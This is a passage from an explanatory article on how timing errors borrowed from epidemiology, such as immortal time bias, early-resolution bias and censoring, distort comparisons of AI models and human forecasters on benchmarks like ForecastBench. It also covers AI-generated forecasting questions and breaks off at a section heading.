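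These mistakes are common. Hansford and colleagues cite a survey of 200 observational drug studies in which more than 75% had at least one avoidable bias from misaligned dates.

### The target trial framework

As a remedy, Hansford and colleagues recommend imagining the randomised trial that would answer the question, then imitating it with the available records. Epidemiologists call this imagined trial the target trial. Investigators first write down its design: who is eligible, which treatments it compares, how people get into each group, when follow-up starts and ends, what counts as the outcome and how they will analyse the data. They then match each part to the records and adjust for differences between the groups that randomisation would have balanced.

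In a real trial, a patient becomes eligible, joins a group and enters follow-up at practically the same moment, called time zero. The framework requires the same of an observational study, so investigators may use only what they could have known at time zero to decide who takes part and in which group.

This is difficult when two treatments look the same at first. Suppose investigators compare surgery within six months of a lung cancer diagnosis with no surgery. On the day of diagnosis, nobody has had the operation. One solution is to enter each patient twice, once under each plan, and to stop following a copy when the patient's treatment departs from its plan. The investigators then give extra weight to some of the remaining copies to make up for the ones they stopped following. If a patient dies in the third week without surgery, the death counts under both plans, because the patient's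 treatment had been consistent with both.

Another solution is to imitate a series of small trials, one starting every week or month. Researchers used this method to get the aligned result for statins in the table above.

Starting follow-up at the same point for both groups does not make the groups alike. Morita and colleagues examined the records of 148,118 people in Japan who took statins, 3,366 of whom later added a fibrate, another drug that lowers blood fats. When follow-up began at entry into the study, the fibrate users had fewer heart attacks and strokes than the non-users (hazard ratio 0.83). When the researchers instead followed each user from the day they started the fibrate, and a matched non-user from the same point after entry, the hazard ratio was 1.18 (1.03–1.36).

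Randomised trials in people with diabetes had found no significant difference. The alignment therefore removed a false benefit but left an apparent harm, perhaps because people who needed a second drug were at higher risk in ways the records did not capture. Moving only the users' start gave 1.13, close to the aligned result. The formula predicts a small bias here because only about 2% of patients switched.

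### Two forecasters who know the same rate

The following example is illustrative. An event has a 50% chance of occurring within 100 days, and its daily rate is constant. The chance that it has not occurred by day *t* is 2^(−*t*/100). If it still hasn't occurred on day 50, the chance that it will do so in the remaining 50 days is

1 − 2^(−50/100) = 0.293.

A tester has many questions of this kind. A person forecasts 0.5 on day 0, and a model forecasts 0.293 on day 50. The tester scores both on the questions still open on day 50, of which 29.3% will come out yes. The person's Brier score is 0.25, as it always is for a forecast of 0.5. The model's is

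0.293 × (1 − 0.293)² + 0.707 × 0.293² = 0.207.

The model appears to be the better forecaster, but both forecasters use the same rate. The model's advantage comes from forecasting after 50 days had passed without the event. That advantage, 0.043, is larger than the 0.026 gap between the superforecasters and the best model in ForecastBench's first round.

The tester kept only the questions that were still open on day 50, which turned the first 50 days into immortal time. The person's forecast had to allow for an event in those days, but the tester removed every question on which one occurred. To make the comparison fair, the tester could get the model's forecast on day 0 or ask the person again on day 50.

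The error can also favour the earlier forecaster. Suppose the event has a 90% chance of happening within 100 days, again at a constant rate. A forecast of 0.9 on day 0 scores 0.09 on average over all the questions. On day 50, the correct forecast for the questions still open is 0.684, which scores 0.216 on average. If the tester scores each forecaster on the questions that were open when they forecast, the model looks far worse, even though both forecasts are based on the same rate. This happens because the easy questions, on which the event happened quickly, had closed before the model started.

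### What waiting is worth in practice

Real forecasters who wait learn that nothing has happened yet, and they also see the news that arrives in the meantime. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of the Prophet Arena benchmark, reports that both models and market prices generally became more accurate as resolution approached. Some models did better than the market long before resolution, but the market did best in the final hours.

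In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) tested how much the choice of date affects such a comparison. They asked ten models about the same 150 markets on Kalshi, an American prediction exchange, at five points between each market's opening and close. They compared each model's Brier score with that of the market price on the same date. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's error was 17% smaller than the market's just after opening and 83% larger just before the close. Four of the ten models beat the market at the first point, and none did at the last.

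A tester who chose only one of these dates could therefore report either result. The percentages exaggerate the change because the market's error is small near the close, so even a minor difference is large in proportion to it. The researchers give no confidence intervals. They ran the test as a backtest with date-filtered search, so leaked pages may have helped the models at any of the five points.

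People in forecasting tournaments can also gain by waiting. The usual score averages a forecaster's errors over the days when they had a forecast in place, so someone who joins in the last week is scored only on the easiest days. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, rescored 9,694 people on 498 questions from a four-year geopolitical tournament. They tried several scores that account for the missing days, for example by counting each one as an uninformed forecast.

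Under the usual score, people who were trained in probability or worked in teams did slightly better than others. Under the alternative scores, neither group had a significant advantage, so some of their apparent skill may have come from forecasting later. But the alternative scores also penalise people who join late for reasons unrelated to skill. In the researchers' simulations, the proposed time-weighted scores lost their advantage over the usual one when a forecaster's delay had nothing to do with ability.

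### The clocks in a live test

A live test has at least five dates that can differ between forecasters. In a ForecastBench round they are as follows:

| Date | In ForecastBench | Effect if forecasters differ |
|---|---|---|
| Question written | At least ten days before the deadline | A later question can reflect newer events |
| Price frozen | Ten days before the deadline | Some forecasters rely on an older price |
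| Search run | Whenever an entrant's system runs on the due date | Systems read different news |
| Forecast due | The end of the due date | Later forecasters have less of the future to predict |
| Training cutoff | Different for every model, often months earlier | Models without search have knowledge of different ages |

The people and models in a round had only roughly the same information, although Karger and colleagues write that they faced the same information environment. A model that searched the web on the due date could read news published after a person had answered early in the ten-day survey. But in the 2025 version, the models that the organisers run themselves read no news, so the difference can favour either side.

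Entrants may see a market price that the organisers froze when they drew the questions, ten days before forecasts were due. *The copier line* compares this frozen price with the price on the due date for 3,175 resolved market questions. The frozen price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the later price 0.0767, so ten days of trading reduced the error by 9%.

This is enough to affect a ranking. ForecastBench gives market questions half the weight in its overall score, so a system that copied the newer price instead of the older one would gain about 0.004 on that score. That is roughly a fifth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters on the 2025 leaderboard. The gain is probably larger on uncertain questions, because about half of the market questions had a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1, which left little room for improvement.

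The organisers measure the difficulty of a market question by the newer price. A system that relies on the older price in its prompt is therefore at a disadvantage of 0.0076 on average. It can avoid this by looking up the current price, as Bastani and colleagues point out, but only if it has web access.

Comparisons with a model that has no search tool raise the same issue over a longer period. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares each model with the market price at the model's training cutoff, because the closing price reflects later news that could not have been in the training data. This match is sensible but approximate, since developers usually give the cutoff as a month and the study uses the first day of that month. If a model's training data runs to the end of the month, it can include up to 30 days of news that the price does not reflect.

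The time on a forecast can also differ from the time the system made it. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) describes a live log of 96-hour forecasts of carbon dioxide emissions from Nordic electricity production. Each forecast nominally starts at midnight, but the software issues it a few hours later, when some of the hours it covers have already passed. This does no harm here because the data given to the model ends at midnight, but a model with web access could look up later data.

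Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, separate searching from forecasting so that the search date is the same for every model. Starting in September 2026, their software queried four commercial search services about 150 market questions every two days while the questions were open, and saved the results. They marked late collections as missed and did not try to reconstruct them. Once the outcomes were known, they gave the saved results to the models in chronological order.

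When Tao and colleagues repeated the searches after the questions had settled, the results all but revealed the outcome for up to 92% of the questions, despite date filters. The saved results avoid this problem. They also show that a comparison can depend on the search service, since switching services changed a model's Brier score by as much as 0.043, more than the spread between the models. Because the models forecast after the event, they might still remember the outcome, so Tao and colleagues test a model only on question sets that opened after its release.

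### Grouping systems by what they did later

Leaderboards often rank a system only after it has completed a minimum number of forecasts. Metaculus (2026), for example, lists a model once it has enough forecasts for comparison. This minimum makes scores more reliable, but it can also lead to the same error the investigator made with the useless drug.

Suppose 100 teams enter equally good systems. Their average Brier scores in each round differ only by luck, following a bell curve with a mean of 0.200 and a standard deviation of 0.020. After the first round, the 50 teams with the worse scores, which averaged 0.216, withdraw. The remaining 50 averaged 0.184. In the second round they average 0.200, because their systems were never better than the others. Their average over both rounds is 0.192.

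Systems that stayed in service scored 0.192 and systems that left scored 0.216, but this difference does not show that experience improves forecasting. A system with a bad first round was withdrawn and could not become a long-serving one, just as a patient who died in the first month after discharge could not become a user. Scoring the surviving systems only on rounds after the withdrawal removes this false advantage.

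A waiting period causes no such problem if it applies to everyone regardless of results. ForecastBench's 50-day wait meets this condition, provided that teams cannot delete an entry during it. But if organisers drop systems for incomplete answers, they can hide the failures of a system that tends to crash on difficult questions. Filling in the missing forecasts by a fixed rule, as ForecastBench does for small gaps, keeps those failures in the score.

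Comparing systems that join at different times is also difficult. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) notes that they answer different questions. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a live test of models that forecast series of numbers, compares each pair of models only on tasks that both completed. A new model's rank is provisional until it shares enough tasks with the others. The pairwise comparison gives both models the same starting date on every task. But if one model fails to complete the hardest tasks, the comparison excludes those tasks for both.

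Random assignment does not prevent this kind of error. In *Immortal time bias from selection*, Goncalves and Suzuki (2025) point out that deciding after treatment who is eligible can bias experiments as well as observational studies. Suppose a tester gives a search tool to a random half of a model's runs and discards any run that exceeds a time limit. If searching takes longest on hard questions, the search group will lose more of them. Its average score will rise even if the tool is useless.

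The number of searches a model makes is also determined after the starting date. In the *TimeSeek* results, Claude did better than the market when it made between four and seven searches and worse when it made 13 or more. These results don't show that a limit of seven would improve its forecasts, because Claude decided how often to search as it went along and may have searched more when a question was hard. *TimeSeek* gives the same warning.

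### How far the analogy holds

The analogy is exact when the tester sorts questions, with an open question corresponding to a living patient and the event to death. Suppose a system faces 1,000 questions with the 50% chance from the earlier example, and revises its forecasts for a random half of those still open on day 50. Counted from day 0, the event occurs on 29% of the revised questions and 61% of the others. Revising a forecast obviously doesn't prevent the event, and the difference arises from the same arithmetic as in the example of the useless drug.

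For AI systems, the problem only resembles immortal time bias. A patient dies once, while a system's score builds up over many questions, and a team may withdraw a system for reasons such as cost. The error still comes from selecting on what happened later, but it is closer to ordinary selection bias than to a period in which failure is impossible. The ten-day price gap resembles immortal time bias even less, because it gives forecasters unequal information about the same questions and doesn't require any group of questions to survive longer than another.

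Testers can also measure directly how much extra time helps, by having the same system forecast the same questions on day 0 and again on day 50 and comparing the scores. Epidemiologists cannot make this comparison within a single patient, because no one can both start a drug at discharge and wait a month to start it.

### A protocol for the dates

These rules apply the target trial's alignment to a forecasting test, and several follow *ForecastGym*. The first also draws on *EnergyBench* (2026), a live test of forecasts for European power markets, which notes that only fixing comparisons before the data arrive fully removes an analyst's freedom to choose among them.

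1. **Before the round opens:** publish the questions, the entry rules and the comparisons to report. List every system that enters, and keep it in the results whatever it does later.
2. **Time zero:** choose one forecast date for each question from the calendar, never by counting back from the outcome. Remove any question that settles before that date, for all forecasters alike.
3. **Forecasts:** collect them from people and systems on the same day. If people need longer, record when each person answered and compare the answer with a model's forecast from that day.
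4. **Prices:** copy the market price at time zero, show everyone the same figure or show it to nobody, and use that figure as the market's own forecast.
5. **Searches:** run them on the forecast date and save the results with the time of each search. Mark a late search as missed.
6. **Training cutoffs:** record each model's stated cutoff and release date. If a model will forecast from saved evidence after the event, use only questions that opened after its release.
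7. **Closing time:** stop accepting forecasts at the deadline, the start of the event or the settlement of the question, whichever comes first. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) left a larger margin and stopped trading three hours before resolution.
8. **Scoring:** start every comparison at time zero, and fill in missing forecasts by a rule published before the round.

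## Questions that settle early, late or not at all

Forecasters who start on the same day can still get misleading scores if the tester counts the results too soon. Many forecasting questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. Such a question can settle as yes on any day before the deadline, but it can usually settle as no only at the deadline. An early count therefore contains too many yes answers. This early-resolution bias favours forecasters who give high probabilities.

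### How an early count can reverse a ranking

Suppose 1,000 unrelated events each have a 20% chance of happening within a year, at a constant rate. One forecaster correctly gives each event a probability of 0.2, and another says 0.6. After three months, the number of events that have happened should be about

1,000 × (1 − 0.8^(1/4)) = 54.

All 54 settled questions came out yes, and the other 946 are still open. On the settled questions, the correct forecaster has a Brier score of 0.64 and the other has 0.16. These scores stay the same as more events happen during the year, until about 800 questions settle as no on the last day. The correct forecaster then scores 0.16 and the other 0.32, so the ranking reverses.

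Most tests mix questions with different deadlines, which weakens the bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose the tester also has 500 questions that have reached their deadlines, each about an event that also had a 20% chance. Adding the 54 early results raises the share of yes answers from 20% to 28%. A forecaster who says 0.3 for everything now scores 0.201 and beats the correct forecaster, who scores 0.207. On the 500 questions alone, the correct forecaster would have won with a score of 0.16, against 0.17 for the other.

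The bias is reversed for questions about whether something will last. If the question is whether a minister will stay in office until December, only a "no" can come early. Questions about scheduled events, such as elections, have neither bias, because the answer becomes known on the same day whether it is yes or no.

### A perfect forecaster who looks wrong

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events, each with its own bell curve of possible dates and a randomly chosen deadline. The simulated forecaster knew every curve and gave the exact probability that each event would happen before its deadline. Lehmann then checked whether the forecaster was well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 30% of the events it gave a 30% probability happened.

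Lehmann made this check at ten dates during the simulation. At the first nine, events had happened more often than the forecasts implied, so the perfect forecaster's probabilities seemed too low. The forecasts matched the frequencies only at the last date, when every deadline had passed.

The same effect appears in real data. In August 2024, Lehmann collected 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 resolved questions from Metaculus. Only 35 of the questions had deadlines after the collection date. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, and another was whether the US government would put the gray wolf back on its list of threatened or endangered species before 2030. Including these 35 questions raised the frequency of events for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

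The direction of this shift was certain in advance because Lehmann treats all 35 as events that happened. We should also expect a shift of this size, even though the 35 made up only 1.7% of the questions. If about 30% of the other events happened, adding 35 that all did would raise the overall share by 1.2 points.

Early-resolution bias can also make a forecaster whose probabilities are too high look well calibrated in an early count, because the excess of yes answers offsets the error.

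### Selecting by scheduled date

The remedy is to select questions by their scheduled date, not the date they settled. The tester scores a question only after its deadline has passed, even if the answer was known years earlier. The Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021, but under this rule the question about the palace should not have counted until September 2026.

This rule can require a long wait. In 2008, the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California. The forecasts gave one area less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7, and it had one of magnitude 7.1 in 2019. Nobody can fairly score the full set of forecasts until 2038, even though this one looks like a failure. Lehmann suggests that a tester who can't wait could assume a constant yearly risk and work out what each forecast implied for the years so far, though the result would depend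 on that assumption.

Asking for probabilities at several dates from the start is better. If the Survey had given a probability for each year, we could score its forecasts for the years that have passed. Karger and colleagues did something similar in ForecastBench by giving its dataset questions eight resolution dates. One question template is whether a vaccine for a given disease will have been developed by the resolution date. Even if the answer becomes known early, each forecast is scored only once its date arrives.

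Some questions also settle late, for example because an agency delays a report or a platform's moderators disagree. If a tester drops these questions, the remaining ones may be unusually clear-cut. A fixed waiting period after the deadline lets most late questions settle, and the tester can report how many were still undecided at the end.

### What a settled question reveals in a backtest

In a backtest, selecting only questions that have already resolved can also give away the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. The traveller could know the answer only if it were yes, because a no would not be final until 2040.

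A question's inclusion in a set of resolved questions can also reveal that the answer is no. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model given this question in 2025 as part of a resolved set could infer that the answer was no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. This is logical leakage, and it requires no memory of the event or leaked article. The model needs only the approximate date of the test and the fact that the tester knows the answer.

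*Pitfalls* looked for such questions in two published datasets. Danny Halawi and colleagues built the first from questions resolved by January 2024, and at least 3.8% of its questions had settled early, including one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In the later PROPHET dataset, with questions resolved by August 2024, at least 10% had settled early.

Even these small shares could noticeably affect a model's score. A forecast of 0.2 for an event that happened has a Brier score of 0.64. If a model would otherwise score 0.64 on every revealing question, recognising these questions and answering them correctly with certainty would improve its average score by 0.024 on the first dataset and 0.064 on the second. For comparison, the superforecasters' lead in ForecastBench's first round was 0.026. There is no evidence that any model used these clues, and if all models used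 them equally, their ranking would not change.

The fix is again to select questions by when they were scheduled to resolve. *Pitfalls* recommends keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied a similar rule to questions from Metaculus and Manifold. They kept only questions that were originally due to resolve between May 1 and August 15, 2024, and did resolve in that period.

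Requiring both dates to fall in the period is right for a forecast made on May 1, when questions that had already settled would no longer be open. For a forecast dated to January, the months before May would be immortal time, because the set would exclude any question on which the event happened in those months. It would therefore lack some questions due in the summer that had already settled yes, and would contain too many no answers.

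### Censoring and loss to follow-up

Almost every cohort study in epidemiology has incomplete outcomes. When Doll and Hill published their first results on the British doctors, most of the doctors were still alive. Statisticians call a person censored when they know the outcome had not occurred by a certain date but don't know whether or when it occurred later.

The usual methods keep censored people in the calculation for as long as investigators observed them. The same approach would work for the 1,000 questions in the example. Over the first three months, the questions were open for a total of about 243 years, and 54 events happened. That is a rate of 0.223 per year, which implies a 1 − e^(−0.223) = 20% chance of an event within a year. The early results therefore give the right answer if the tester also counts the open questions and the rate stays constant.

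Lehmann thinks the comparison with survival analysis is only partly apt. Survival analysis usually describes a population, such as patients with the same disease, while forecasting questions may have nothing in common. The average rate for a mixture of wars, product launches and court rulings is not very informative about any one of them.

Censoring is harmless if it is unrelated to a person's risk, as when a study ends on the same date for everyone. It is a greater problem when people drop out for reasons related to their health. This is called informative censoring, and loss to follow-up is a common cause.

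Suppose a study follows 500 frail people with a 30% risk of death and 500 healthy people with a 10% risk. The true death rate is 20%. If half the frail people move away and the investigators never learn whether they died, the study records 75 deaths among the remaining 250 frail people and 50 among the healthy. The apparent death rate is 125 out of 750, or 16.7%.

Investigators can correct this by counting each remaining frail person twice. That gives 150 + 50 = 200 deaths among 1,000 people, which is 20% again. But the correction works only if they recorded who was frail, and if the frail people who left had the same risk as those who stayed.

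Forecasting questions can be lost in a similar way. Suppose a test asks whether violence will rise in each of 50 countries, and the organisation that collects the data has to leave the three where fighting gets worst. Dropping those three questions would make rises in violence look less common than they were and favour forecasters who gave low probabilities.

### Weighting the Brier score

Medical researchers use weights of this kind in the survival Brier score, which measures how well a model predicts whether people will still be free of an event at a chosen time *τ*. Let *S* be the predicted probability that a person is event-free at *τ*, and *G*(*t*) the probability that a person is still under observation at time *t*. Each person then contributes as follows:

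| What happened to the person | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Event at time *t*, no later than *τ* | *S*² / *G*(*t*) |
| Still event-free and under observation at *τ* | (1 − *S*)² / *G*(*τ*) |
| Lost before *τ* without the event | 0 |

If a quarter of people have dropped out by time *τ*, *G*(*τ*) is 0.75 and each remaining event-free person counts as 1.33 people.

*When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022) finds that this score rewards the true probability if dropping out is unrelated to the event and the observations continue long enough. It also cites earlier work showing that, when dropping out depends on people's characteristics, a wrong prediction can score better than the truth.

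A further problem can arise if many people are still event-free when the study ends. Let *s* be the true probability of being event-free at *τ*, and *ε* the probability of reaching the end of the data without either having the event or dropping out. Zobolas and colleagues find that the prediction with the best expected score is

(*s* − *ε*/*G*(*τ*)) / (1 − *ε*/*G*(*τ*)),

which is lower than *s*. With *s* = 0.8, *G*(*τ*) = 0.7 and *ε* = 0.2, it is 0.72. The score would then favour a model that predicts a 28% risk over one that correctly predicts 20%.

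This resembles early-resolution bias. In the derivation, people who reach the end without an event lose part of their weight, so predicting too many events looks better. The problem should be much smaller in a study that records these people as event-free up to its closing date and scores only earlier times. Zobolas and colleagues also found that the distortion grows at later evaluation times. For a time-averaged version of the score, they suggest stopping at about the 80th percentile of follow-up. They consider earlier comparisons based on that version largely trustworthy.

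Weighting can't correct the three-month count of the 1,000 questions. They all have the same deadline and nobody has followed any of them that far, so *G* at the deadline is zero and the formula would divide by zero. Weighting can help only when at least some questions have reached their deadlines.

### Scoring open questions against the crowd

ForecastBench originally included open market questions by using the crowd's forecast in place of the missing outcome. Until a question resolved, its provisional score was the squared difference between the model's forecast and the crowd's forecast from the previous day. Karger and colleagues argued that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date gets closer.

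If the crowd's current probability *q* is correct, this method ranks forecasters properly. The eventual squared error of a forecast *f* should average (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), and the second term is the same for everyone. In the worked example, the correct probability for a question still open after three months is 1 − 0.8^(3/4) = 0.154. Scoring the open questions against a crowd that says 0.154 gives these results:

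| What the tester scores | Forecast of 0.2 | Forecast of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Settled questions only, after three months | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| All questions, with open ones scored against the crowd, after three months | 0.037 | 0.197 |
| All questions, at the end of the year | 0.16 | 0.32 |

The correct forecaster is ahead by 0.16 in both of the last two rows, so a correct crowd removes the bias from the comparison, but scores taken at different times still aren't comparable. The same forecast of 0.2 scores 0.037 after three months and 0.16 after a year, because measuring a forecast's distance from the crowd leaves out the remaining uncertainty. A model with many open questions would therefore look better than one whose questions had all resolved.

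The method also assumes that the crowd is right. Suppose the crowd says 0.4 for an event whose true probability is 0.2. A forecaster who says 0.2 gets a provisional score of 0.04, while one who copies the crowd gets a perfect 0. *Pitfalls* points out that any system able to look up the market could do very well on open questions by copying it. No forecaster can show that it is better than the crowd until the outcomes are known. The crowd is also likely to be least reliable on questions with distant deadlines, where its forecast has to substitute for the outcome the longest.

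### How ForecastBench treats open questions now

Slides from ForecastBench (2025) still gave the original rule, but the leaderboard has since changed. According to *The copier line*, the superforecasters' market score in August 2026 came from the 57 market questions that had resolved, out of the 90 they had answered in July 2024. The analysis doesn't report what happened to the other 33, or whether the organisers exclude questions that settled early.

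If they don't exclude them, the current market scores may have some early-resolution bias. The adjustment for difficulty would not remove this bias. On the tournament leaderboard, the adjustment subtracts the market price's squared error from the forecaster's. Suppose the market price was 0.2, the correct probability, for all 1,000 events in the example. After three months, the forecaster who said 0.6 would have an adjusted score of 0.16 − 0.64 = −0.48 and appear far better than the market. At the end of the year, the adjusted score would be 0.32 − 0.16 = 0.16, which is worse than the market.

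The bias would probably be larger for new models, which join the leaderboard after 50 days, than for the superforecasters, whose questions have had two years to settle. Bastani and colleagues list three market questions from the round of September 28, 2025. One, about casualties in fighting between India and Pakistan, could settle either way within 50 days because its deadline was two days after the forecasts were due. The other two asked whether US health officials would report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026, and whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. By November 17, 50 days after the round, these could have settled as yes but were very unlikely to have settled as no.

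The organisers justify the 50-day wait by the stability of the rankings. *The copier line* reports that their measure of stability for market questions levelled off at around 0.8 to 0.9, and that about 70% of models in the top quarter stayed there. This is a good reason to ignore the first few weeks of scores, but a stable ranking can still be inaccurate. If early results consistently favour models that lean towards yes, those models can stay ahead for months.

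When a model joins after the wait, only its 7-day and 30-day forecasts on dataset questions have come due. Its first ranking is therefore weak evidence of how well it can predict events a year or more ahead.

Metaculus handles the problem differently. Lehmann notes that its public track record corrects for questions that settled early.

### A surrogate endpoint that failed

The crowd's forecast in ForecastBench's original scoring is like a surrogate endpoint in medicine. Researchers measure a surrogate endpoint in place of the outcome patients care about, usually because it is available sooner. For example, a trial of a heart drug may measure blood pressure after six months because counting strokes would take years.

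One surrogate failed badly in the 1980s. Doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them, hoping to prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this directly. Its investigators selected patients whose extra beats, the surrogate, had decreased on the drugs, then randomly assigned 1,498 of them to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, the death rate was more than twice as high on the drugs (63 of 755 patients, or 8.3%) as on placebo (26 of 743, or 3.5%).

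The extra heartbeats did predict death, but researchers were wrong to assume that a treatment which reduced them would also reduce deaths. A measurement that predicts who is at risk can still be a poor guide to whether an intervention works. Developers risk the same mistake if they improve a model's score on a stand-in for accuracy.

### Checking forecasts for consistency

When outcomes are missing, we can also check whether a model's forecasts are logically consistent. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, at least one forecast must be wrong, and we can see this years before the vote. Paleka and colleagues designed ten checks of this kind. One tests whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. Another compares the forecasts for two separate events with the forecast that both will happen.

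They measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For an event with probability *a* and its opposite with probability *b*, this is

−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

The result is zero when *a* and *b* add up to 1, and about 0.01 for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6. Paleka and colleagues counted any result of 0.01 or more as a failure, and by this standard OpenAI's o1-mini failed on 58% of the pairs they made from Metaculus and Manifold questions.

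They then tested whether more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, using about a dozen forecasters built on eight models from 2024. This table gives the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score, so a positive figure means that inconsistent forecasters tended to be less accurate:

| Measure | Platform questions | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
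| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two events and "either of them" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The check on conditional probabilities did best, but with ten checks and so few forecasters, some high correlations could be due to luck. The combined measure was only slightly better than MMLU, which doesn't test forecasting. An alternative measure of inconsistency did better, with combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. Part of the link probably exists because stronger models are better at most things.

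Paleka and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the heart-drug trial. They built a system that adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to make them more consistent. Although inconsistency was a sign of poor forecasting, the system improved results only on the checks it targeted, and did not reliably improve results on other checks or make the forecasts more accurate.

Uninformed forecasts can also easily be consistent. A model that gives every event a probability of 0.5 passes several of the checks, including the one that tests whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. Consistency checks are therefore most useful for finding faults in forecasts that nobody can score yet. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 such checks for questions that run until 2028.

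### The incentive to overstate early events

Early settlement can affect forecasts as well as scores. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider a forecaster who prefers to be rewarded sooner. The forecaster gets credit for a high probability as soon as the event happens, but has to wait until the deadline to get credit for a low probability if it doesn't. An impatient forecaster therefore gains by giving a higher probability than they believe.

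Hoga and Lehmann use a best-of-three match in which Alice has won the first game. Let *p* be the probability that she wins the match and *p*₂ the probability that she does so in the second game. The forecaster values a reward after the second game 1 + *r* times as much as one after the third. With Brier scoring, the forecast *f* that looks best to this person minimises

(1 − *p*)*f*² + (*p* + *p*₂*r*)(1 − *f*)²,

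which gives

*f* = (*p* + *p*₂*r*) / (1 + *p*₂*r*).

If the players are equally good, *p* is 0.75 and *p*₂ is 0.5. With *r* = 0.1, the impatient forecaster's best forecast is 0.762. It would equal the honest forecast of 0.75 only if the forecaster were perfectly patient or the match couldn't end early.

They looked for this effect in Metaculus data, comparing 775 questions about scheduled events with 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. To avoid early-resolution bias, they used only questions whose answers had to be known by August 2024. For each of 202 forecasters, they compared answers on the two types of question, adjusting for differences in topic.

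The average forecast was 32.9% for scheduled events that happened 30% of the time, and 36.4% for events that happened just as often but could come early. Hoga and Lehmann estimate that removing the extra error would have improved the Brier score on events that could come early by more than 3.5%.

This is good evidence that forecasters overestimate the likelihood of events that can come early, but weaker evidence that impatience is the reason. They may simply expect too much to happen. Hoga and Lehmann argue against this explanation because forecasts were too low in a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen. But someone who expects too much to happen would also make that error.

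They consider four remedies:

- **Larger rewards for later results** could cancel out the impatience, but organisers would need to know how impatient each forecaster is.
- **Removing rewards** would also remove the incentive to be accurate, and forecasters would still care about their reputations.
- **Correcting the forecasts afterwards** requires knowing how much each forecaster exaggerated.
- **Waiting until a fixed date to score everyone**, even if the event has already happened, is the option they prefer in most cases.

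An AI model's developer may want a high place on a leaderboard within weeks. Training can also teach a model to overestimate without anyone intending it. Lehmann warns that models trained on early results may become worse forecasters. In the mixed set of 554 questions described earlier, 28% of the answers were yes, although the true probability was 20%. A model trained on that set would learn to forecast 28%.

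## Choosing the questions and deciding what happened

A forecasting test with the right dates can still mislead if its questions are unlike the ones people need answered, or if the recorded answers are wrong. AI now does much of the work of choosing questions and determining the answers. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write the questions, select the best ones and later determine the answers.

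### From a news story to a question

Each question starts from a seed, a text that suggests a subject. Bosse and colleagues used 2,500 seeds: 2,000 news articles and 500 revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500. In late September and early October 2025, an agent with web access read each seed and proposed up to seven rough questions. A second agent added definitions, dates and a source that would settle the answer. This process produced 14,073 questions due to resolve between October 15 and December 31.

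Web access was important because, in earlier trials without it, models wrote questions about events that could no longer happen, such as whether a space mission would launch this year when it had already been postponed to next year. They also made up sources for deciding the answers.

Four more agents then checked each question:

| Check | What the agent judged | What a question needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
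| Quality | Whether more research and better judgement should improve the forecast | "Great", the top of four grades |
| Ambiguity | Whether informed people would agree on the outcome | "Great" |
| Resolvability | Whether an AI agent could find the answer alone | "Very certainly yes", meaning a chance above 95% |
| Triviality | How likely the event was, in a quick forecast | Nothing in the end |

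The team had planned to drop questions with a quick forecast below 2% or above 98%, but kept them because there were so few. Finally, software grouped similar questions and a language model removed duplicates, leaving 1,499 questions, about 11% of the total.

Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of the generated questions. They accepted about 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

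In January 2026, agents resolved all 1,499 questions. To check the answers, an expert forecaster resolved a random 100 questions by hand. The expert would have annulled three of them, or excluded them for having no valid answer. The expert disagreed with the system on four of the 100 questions. The system had given the wrong yes-or-no answer to two and had failed to annul the other two.

Bosse and colleagues estimated the underlying rates by assuming beforehand that any rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. In effect, this adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the sample:

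- Questions needing annulment: (3 + 1)/(100 + 2) = 3.9%, so about 96% were sound.
- Wrong resolutions: (4 + 1)/(100 + 2) = 4.9%, so about 95% were correct.

The 95% intervals are wide, at 1.1% to 8.4% for annulments and 1.6% to 9.8% for errors. Bosse and colleagues compare their annulment rate favourably with the historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, but 8% is inside their interval. Many Metaculus questions also stay open for years, which leaves more time for problems that lead to annulment. Only one expert checked the answers, so we don't know how often two experts would have agreed.

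### What the selection leaves out

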